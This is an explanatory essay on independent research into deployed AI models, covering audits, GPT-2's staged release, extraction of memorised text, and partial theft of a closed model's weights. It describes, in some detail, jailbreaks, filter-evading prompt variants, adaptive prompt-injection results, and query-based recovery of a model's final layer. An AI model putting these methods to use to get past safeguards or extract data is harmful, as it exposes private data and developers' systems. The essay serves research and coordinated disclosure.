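# Independent research on deployed AI models: whether it has made them safer, and how it has shaped the debate over open and closed models

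## What counts as independent research, and as an improvement in safety

Independent research on deployed AI models is done by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs, on models that the public or paying customers already use. They include academics, artists, charities, government institutes and security firms. They look for flaws, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions when a question is phrased a certain way. Much of their recent work concerns foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

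In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that independent research had uncovered unexpected flaws, aided companies' own efforts, and informed policy discussion, including about how safe open models are compared with closed ones.

Some parts of that claim have much more evidence behind them than others. The group cited about twenty studies of released models as evidence of flaws. They cited the same studies as evidence that research had helped companies, but didn't name a repair that any company had made in response or a measurement of a model before and after one. As evidence of influence on the debate over open and closed models, they cited two earlier pieces of writing, one of them by two of the 23. They were also asking for a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith under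 stated rules. The claim may well be right, but whether research made a model safer needs to be checked case by case.

### Weights, safeguards and ways around them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, and run the model offline on a powerful enough computer. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or a partner company, and users can only send requests to a service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "open-weight" does not mean "open source", since developers who publish weights often keep the training code and data private.

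A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. For example, a chatbot may be trained to refuse to draft a blackmail letter, or a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, may block those it flags as harmful. Account bans are safeguards too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as rewording the request so that the chatbot writes the letter. A universal jailbreak is a single wording that works across many kinds of harmful request.

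Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its own letters so that it drafts medical notes in the clinic's style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone who has the weights alters the model.

The difference between open and closed models matters most once someone has found a flaw. The company behind a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot recall the copies people already have or count on them to update. However, far more people can examine an open-weight model. Those who weigh these two effects often ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose.

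### Degrees of independence

The 2024 paper counted any testing of a released model by people outside the company as independent, whether or not the company consented. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and to continue testing over time. Few outside testers meet all these conditions, so it makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree.

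Testers also differ in how much of a model they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work for testing organisations, defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights. Most outside testers of closed models get only black-box access, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights.

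Unpaid academics and ordinary users have the fewest ties to the developer, and on a closed service they see roughly what any customer sees. When the service refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether the model declined, a filter caught the question or the interface cut off the answer, as Longpre and colleagues observed in a 2024 paper. They stand to gain a publication or a reputation, so they probably favour striking failures over dull ones. They can also lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reported suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, and thought that fear of reprisal pushed some researchers towards tamer subjects.

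Non-profit testers can refuse AI companies' money but still depend on them for access. METR, which studies the most advanced AI agents, relies mainly on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on testers in that position to avoid findings that might put future access at risk. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

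Government institutes have had some of the deepest access so far. Developers have let the British and American institutes test models before release, and in some pilots have shown testers the models' written reasoning and internal documents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives priority to misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, effects on society, and systems that act on their own. Such institutes do not need a company's money, but they still rely largely on its cooperation, and governments have their own stake in the result. The institutes' ten-member international network, NAAIMES (2026), lists building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI among its aims. Its members do not share control equally. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks and translated test data while Singapore and the United Kingdom led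 the testing, and that no record shows Kenya running a model.

Paid contractors work under agreements that are usually confidential and often limit what they may publish, and they have an obvious interest in being hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from the collapsed energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Testers who work inside a company may see more than other outsiders, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much company control over their access, notes or records can undermine the assessment. Bug bounties, by contrast, give outsiders an incentive to find flaws, because they pay only when someone reports one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposed remedies, including pooled funding, rotating assessors and a legal right to publish critical findings.

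Some researchers work at rival or partner firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have tested each other's models. These researchers have skill and computing power that few academics can match, and they see whatever the two companies agree to show. A rival gains commercially from an embarrassing finding, but it also has a reason to go easy if the testing is mutual. A partner that sells the model has a financial stake in the results. None of these interests makes a result false, and a flaw that others can reproduce is real whoever found it. The interests have more effect on which flaws researchers look for and which ones the public hears about.

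### Four conditions for an improvement

To say that outside research made a model safer, a case has to show four things:

1. Someone outside the company found a flaw.
2. The developer learned of it.
3. The developer changed something because of it.
4. A later measurement shows less failure or less harm.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw can therefore exist for years without hurting anyone, and a study that finds one has not yet measured any harm.

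There is usually, but not always, a record of whether the developer heard about a flaw. Many researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed time for repair. Others post jailbreaks straight to social media, and many of the researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* did not know what reporting channels existed.

Most claims that research made a model safer are weakest in showing that a report led to a repair. In ordinary software, this link can be documented quite well. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, publishes the date of each report and each release. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in software security, used 1,417 of its advisories to calculate that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. AI developers rarely publish anything comparable about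 how their models behave, and the documents they issue with new models often mention outside testers only briefly. Some repairs also happen without a stated policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) counted 115 AI vendors whose disclosure policies had not been updated for AI flaws, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had patched such flaws anyway.

Even a published fix doesn't show that the outside report made a difference, because the developer's own testers may have already found the flaw or may have been about to find it. The best evidence is a statement from the company that a specific report led to a specific change, but companies have some reason to make such statements when they are flattering and to keep quiet when they are not. Brundage and colleagues do cite problems that the British and American institutes found and developers then fixed,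 but those tests took place before release, so they provide little evidence about models already in use.

Improvements in safety are also hard to measure because developers retrain closed models, adjust them to run more cheaply and alter the software around them, sometimes without notice and sometimes in the middle of a test. If a jailbreak works in March and fails in June, the developer may have fixed it in response to a researcher's report, or a general update may have stopped it. Running the same tests on one version of the model with and without the fix would give a cleaner comparison, but normally only the developer can do this. Open-weight models are easier to study in this respect because a downloaded copy does not change, so anyone can rerun an old test on it.

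The contents of the later test also matter. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attack prompts in 50 families of 20, where the prompts in a family all exploit the same weakness. The model fails on every prompt in ten families and resists the rest, so its failure rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A researcher reports one of the 200. The developer blocks it, tries it again, sees a refusal and closes the case. Retesting only that prompt would now find no failures, but retesting all 1,000 would find a failure rate of 19.9%.

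Had the developer repaired the underlying weakness, the whole family would have gone and the rate would have dropped to 18%. That is better, but it would hardly trouble a persistent attacker. Someone who picks prompts at random and gets twenty tries succeeds at least once about 98.8% of the time before any repair, and still about 98.1% of the time after the better one. (If thousands of people were copying that one prompt from social media, blocking it could prevent real harm that these rates do not show. This is why a count of failures and a count of harms can disagree.)

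The breadth of each repair matters more as reports accumulate. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) explains why. When *k* of *N* prompts still work, a tester drawing at random needs *N/k* draws on average to hit one, so the last few flaws take the longest to find. In the invented example, clearing all 200 prompts takes about 5,900 draws if each repair blocks a single prompt, but about 146 if each repair removes a whole family.

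Real experiments show a similar gap between how well defences stop known attacks and how well they stop attackers who adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adding a well-known safety classifier cut the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak only from 98% to 97.9%, and of another from 50% to 39.9%. Its authors were proposing their own defence, however, so they had reason to make existing ones look weak.

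In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacker faced a defender who could repair the vulnerable code by rewriting it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender did so, though these rounds came from continuing sessions and are not 117 separate trials. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found another way in.

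## 2018 to 2022: product audits and the first argument over withholding a model

An early audit of face-analysis software comes close to meeting all four conditions for an improvement. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, sold software that classified people in photographs as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three services by submitting photographs and recording the results, as any software developer could. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies they tested.

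Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a more balanced set of faces, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two commonly used collections had lighter skin. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, where the first three types counted as lighter skin and the other three as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru also labeled each person male or female based on name, title and appearance, which gave them four subgroups of roughly similar size.

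Share of faces that each service misclassified, spring 2017:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column shows why an overall score would not have revealed the problem. Microsoft's service was right about 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

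The African portraits were often of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. "Gender Shades" tested this using only the South African portraits, which were similar in resolution to the European ones and included people of many skin types. In that subset, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

### The retest

On 19 December 2017 the two researchers privately sent the three companies a copy of their paper with the company names removed. The version with names became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

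*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and extended it to Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Service | In the first audit? | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
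| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

This is close to a controlled test of whether public auditing changes products. In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's services did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the other three had done fifteen months earlier, which suggests that the other three's gains were not simply part of an industry-wide improvement in face analysis. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Most later cases lack this kind of link between a report and a repair.

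The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their services may have been improving from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen the original three companies partly for their market share, not at random. Kairos wasn't untouched by the audit either, since its chief executive had responded to the study publicly, though this would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own work. Even so, the audit probably caused much of the improvement at IBM and Microsoft, while the only evidence that it did so at Megvii is the timing.

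The test included only about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move Amazon's error rate for them by five or six percentage points either way, but the gap between Amazon and Microsoft was far larger. A more serious worry is that companies could have tuned their software to the test. Raji and Buolamwini said that no company had received the photographs, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM tested its own service on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the outside test. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

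The portraits were also easy to classify, with steady lighting and people facing the camera, so error rates on everyday pictures were probably higher. And the services did only one narrow task, labelling a face "male" or "female". In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Fixing one function is therefore weak evidence about another, even within face analysis. It is weaker still for foundation models, because a chatbot can go wrong in ways that nobody has thought to test, whereas anyone with labelled photographs can calculate the error rate of a service that gives only two answers.

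### Company responses and police use

Microsoft attributed its improvement largely to more varied training data, and reported that errors for people with darker skin fell by a factor of up to 20. To get more varied data, IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence for Amazon's cloud business, accused the researchers of spreading "false and misleading conclusions" through the press, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). In a rebuttal that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced in part, Amazon also pointed out that the study had tested only the labelling of faces as male or female, which is a separate function from matching a face to a name.

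Johnson recounts in *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse* that more than 70 researchers defended the study. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reports that they included employees of several Amazon competitors and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon was right that the two functions differ, but NIST later found large racial disparities in matching too. Unlike other vendors, Amazon had not let the government test its algorithm.

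Campaigners then used the audit to argue against police use of face recognition. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law on the subject.

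The timing suggests that the protests prompted these decisions and that the audit had given critics evidence to use. Better accuracy had not resolved the concerns, since IBM and Microsoft had both released improved versions two years before. For people whom police might wrongly identify, the restrictions may have mattered more than the improvements in accuracy, but nobody appears to have measured how either affected wrongful stops or arrests.

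### GPT-2 and the staged release

Buolamwini and Gebru could run their audit because the companies offered their services to any developer. Outsiders could neither buy nor download the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published only the smallest, which had 124 million.

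OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam as dangers. The company called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

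OpenAI then released larger versions in May (355 million parameters), August (774 million) and November (the full 1.5 billion). Between releases, it gave four research groups access to the larger models under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a controlled interface, or both. OpenAI chose the groups, and five researchers from the Cornell and Middlebury projects co-wrote its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). By the standards of the previous section, their research was only partly independent.

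The Cornell project tested whether people believed the model's news stories. In an early round, a person picked the best samples, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. A later round skipped the human selection, and the average credibility score rose only slightly between the two largest models, from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited that small increase as a reason to release the largest model.

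Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written text. The University of Texas at Austin was also studying how hard it is to detect text from fine-tuned models, and the University of Oregon was building tests for bias.

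OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. The difference is large in practice because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 posts on a website with a million genuine ones.

OpenAI also monitored public forums for misuse. It saw people discuss misusing the model, mostly after the initial press coverage, but found no working code and no one carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminal groups. They concluded that there was minimal evidence of misuse and that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, because determined people could replicate the model anyway.

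It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay protected anyone. The lack of visible misuse fits equally well with the delay having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous, and there was no comparison group like Amazon and Kairos to separate the two explanations. The partners' research informed OpenAI's decisions about when to release the model but didn't lead to a repair. The full model could still produce extremist text after fine-tuning, and OpenAI published it with a detector and a written description of its biases.

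### What people argued about in 2019

Much of the dispute was over whether withholding weights would stop anyone likely to do serious harm. Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a copy would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford this, while small organisations trying to defend against it often could not. This is an early version of the argument about marginal risk, and the replications partly supported it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers, so the delay had some influence on what others released.

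Howard took neither side. He thought a few months' warning was valuable, as it is in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected that comparison in February 2019. It pointed out that coordinated disclosure gives a particular company time to fix a particular flaw and ends in publication. No company could fix the public's readiness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

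The critics' most practical complaint was about research access. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, while outside researchers got only the smallest version. EFF objected that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and had then prevented independent researchers from studying those risks or looking for remedies. It asked OpenAI to give academics full access. The partnerships later met part of this demand, but only for groups OpenAI had approved.

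In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington made the stronger claim that people defending against machine-written propaganda need the weights themselves. His team had built Grover, which wrote fake news and also detected it, with at least 92% accuracy on its own articles. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so he thought a serious attacker would build something bigger. His team published the smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were. Zellers was unhappy with that process too, because it was slow and his team had made up the rules alone.

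Solaiman and colleagues had evidence against part of this claim. Their detector built from a model that does not generate text outperformed one of similar size built from GPT-2. Defenders might therefore not need a model's weights if they have a large sample of its output, such as the one OpenAI had published from GPT-2 in May. But this works only if attackers use the model unaltered. To study how fine-tuning affects detection, as the Middlebury and Texas groups did, researchers need a model they can fine-tune.

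Others were concerned with the effect on AI research as a whole. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that open models let researchers check one another's claims and build on them quickly. He also argued that publicity was the best defence against technologies that deceive. He thought Photoshop had done limited damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. He would have accepted a short delay before release if it had a fixed end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that Photoshop was a poor comparison, because fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

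Most of the later arguments about open and closed models were already in circulation in 2019. The exception was the argument that releasing a model's weights lets people remove its safeguards, which didn't apply to GPT-2 because it had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Once the weights were public, researchers could study GPT-2 without asking permission, and some used it to show that language models can reproduce passages of their training data. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its much larger successor, and offered access through a service from 2020. Meta took up the critics' argument in 2022, when it shared OPT-175B, a model similar in size to GPT-3, with researchers. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta said that far more of the AI community needed access to such models to do reproducible research.

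## 2023 to early 2024: outside findings on chatbots and image generators, and what developers changed

Researchers who had found memorised text in GPT-2 later found far more of it in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can reproduce them exactly, especially passages that appeared many times. This can expose personal details or copyrighted work.

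### Memorised text in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The GPT-2 study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), was only partly independent, because some of its researchers worked at OpenAI, which developed the model. Others worked at Google, Apple and several universities. The team collected output from the model and searched Google by hand to see which parts were already online. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, including news headlines and the contact details of a researcher who had posted them on the web. These passages made up roughly 0.00001% of the training data, but the team knew their slow manual checks had probably missed many more.

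In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual searches with an automatic comparison against nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and 50 of them make about 37 English words. In a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, they found 165,628 different memorised sequences. They could give the same model a better test because its weights were public.

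Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, and the other three at universities. ChatGPT seemed at first to reproduce almost no memorised text. With ordinary prompts, memorised passages made up only 0.02% of the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model the team tested, compared with at least 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model not built for conversation. The team then found an odd kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce memorised text about 150 times as often. The team spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 different passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters.

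Of 15,000 outputs that the team examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers, email addresses or birthdays. However, the team could confirm that text was memorised only by finding it on the public web, so the confirmed leaks were of information that other people could already have found. The test could not detect leaks of private or licensed material, and it also missed some public text. The automatic check found 70 of 494 outputs, while the researchers found 150 when they searched the whole web by hand.

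Nasr and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT might have memorised a gigabyte or more of its training data. This estimate is much less certain than the count of 10,000, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at about the same rate as an open model that the team had sampled far more heavily.

### How OpenAI responded

According to the team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team realised on 31 July that the output contained training data, and sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August. They published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. Other people had independently noticed the same behaviour in early August, also without realising where the text came from, so an attacker could have found the flaw even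 if the team had not published.

OpenAI began blocking the prompts around the time of publication. The researchers thanked the company for working with them on the problem, so it is fairly clear that their report led to the fix. In December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service, although Neowin, a technology site, found no explicit ban in the written terms.

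The repair didn't reach every copy of the model. In *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a journalist at The Decoder tried the prompt on the copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Microsoft sold through its own cloud service. The model still began producing random text there, though not on OpenAI's service. The journalist couldn't confirm that the text came from training data, so this is weak evidence of a continuing leak. But it qualifies the claim that the company behind a closed model can fix it for every user at once, because a partner that also runs the model may have to make the repair too.

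Two security engineers at Dropbox, a file storage company that used OpenAI's models in its products, then found a larger gap. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) found that OpenAI's filter blocked the form of prompt that the November paper had emphasised, but not a close variant. The variant recovered memorised text from GPT-3.5 and also from GPT-4, on which the original prompt had not worked. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January the company had widened its filter to block the variant. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and let Dropbox publish in March, before the 90 days OpenAI had requested were over.

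The second repair was faster and broader, probably because OpenAI already had a filter to extend. Dropbox's retest showed that OpenAI had blocked the prompt Dropbox reported, but it did not show how many other variants still worked.

### Whether the memorisation went away

Neither filter removed anything from the model. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that the chatbot's ordinary behaviour was a poor guide to what it had memorised. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from it. It completed only 3.5% correctly, while a related model not built for conversation completed 75%. Training ChatGPT for conversation had mostly hidden the memorised text, so a tester who relied on normal prompts would have concluded that the model was safe.

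*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* borrows a term from software security and describes the prompt as an exploit, a particular way of taking advantage of a weakness. The weakness was that the model had memorised its training data and that unusual input could make it stop responding as a chatbot. Blocking the prompt stopped that exploit but did not fix the weakness.

A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports this view. By then OpenAI had patched the original attack, but the researchers wrote that the general problem remained. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service, the share of outputs containing memorised text rose from 0.3% to 23.7%. OpenAI had given the team free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning for this work, so the company was helping outsiders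 look for weaknesses that its filters did not cover.

A fix for memorisation would probably have to start with the training data. Removing duplicate documents is an obvious remedy, since models memorise repeated passages more readily. Nasr and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without duplicates. Deduplication lowered the estimated number of memorised sequences from 4.4 million to 4.1 million in one size of model, and made almost no difference in a larger one. The researchers thought the method was too coarse, because it removed whole documents but left passages repeated across different documents. They could make this comparison only because Pythia's developers had published both versions of the model and its training data.

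Memorised text was still a problem for closed models two years later. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Their most successful runs with the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team needed a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for the other two. But most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the settings differed too much between models to rank them fairly.

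The team told all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. Ninety days later the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by then, but companies routinely retire older models, so the removal may have been unrelated to the report.

How much a model seems to have memorised also depends on how long a match must be to count. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), A. Feder Cooper, who had worked on all the ChatGPT and book studies above, disputed another group's claim that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That group had counted matches as short as five words. For a book divided into 300 excerpts, its method would generate 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and look for matches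 anywhere in the book. Cooper gave the invented example of "two cups on the table", a phrase that could easily match by chance. Part of it could also come from the prompt, because the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts.

Cooper accepted that commercial models memorise large amounts of copyrighted text and that some of the longer matches in the disputed study were genuine, but was concerned that people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the headline figure. An outside finding can be right that a flaw exists but badly wrong about its size, which matters a great deal to a court or to a developer deciding what to repair first.

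### Recovering part of a closed model's weights

Outsiders also learned something about the weights of closed models, which companies guard more closely than their training data. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid queries. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and four at universities. OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted any weights.

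The leak follows from how language models produce an answer. Before choosing its next token, a model summarises the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. The final layer, a grid of weights **W**, turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is usually a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. If *h* were only 2, each answer would still come with 100,000 scores, but anyone who had seen two different sets could write every later set as a weighted sum of those two. In a real model, this becomes possible after about *h* sets, so counting the independent sets reveals the width. The same calculation recovers **W**, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that the scores alone cannot resolve.

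Carlini and colleagues first tested this on open models, where they could compare their answers with the real weights. For five of the six models, their estimate of the width was within one of the correct figure. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2, for which they calculated 757 instead of the published 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

They then turned to OpenAI's commercial models. The table gives the cost of the queries for four of the five that they tested.

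| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | withheld | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct, which outsiders can rarely establish when they test a closed model. In return, the team accepted limits that a fully independent group might have refused. They did not extract the final layer of the GPT-3.5 models, kept those models' widths secret at OpenAI's request, and deleted the weights they had recovered.

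The practical danger was small, because one layer is a tiny part of a large model and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the others. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing that one layer. Still, this was the first time anyone had extracted exact information about the weights of a commercial language model through its public interface. People who favour closed models assume that the weights stay secret, but this work recovered a small part of them.

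OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out, and the researchers said the changes either prevented the attack or made it more expensive. The attack had relied on one developer option that showed the probabilities of likely tokens and another that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Removing the second option would have been the simplest defence, but developers had legitimate uses for it, such as keeping unwanted words out of an answer.

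Some partial defences left a slower route open. The team calculated that the attack was ten times more expensive when a user could not combine the two options. That would raise the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from $2,000 to $20,000, which might deter a hobbyist, but a rival company could easily pay it. Even if an interface displayed no probabilities, the team's best method still worked, with about 15 times as many queries for each score. Finlayson and colleagues (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same flaw independently and thought that OpenAI appeared to be relying on the inefficiency of the remaining route.

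This case comes closer than the ChatGPT one to meeting the fourth condition, a later measurement, because Carlini and colleagues measured how much harder certain restrictions would make the attack. But they did so on their own methods before publication, and neither company appears to have published a test of the interface it adopted. Researchers have continued to find related leaks. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding in computer arithmetic can reveal information about the scores that the earlier methods could not recover. They demonstrated this leak on public models running on three widely used programs, and described how reordering the calculation would suppress it.

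### What open models revealed about closed ones

Carlini's team had practised on open models before testing OpenAI's, and people looking for jailbreaks could do the same. In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found that attacks they had developed on open models also got past the safeguards of closed ones. Longpre and colleagues later listed this result among the outside findings that had helped AI companies.

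The result supports both sides of the argument over open models. Academics who cannot see inside a closed product can look for its weaknesses in a model they can download, then warn the company. Attackers can practise on the same model without any company seeing their failed attempts or closing their accounts. A developer that keeps its own weights secret can still be attacked with methods people learn from weights that others publish.

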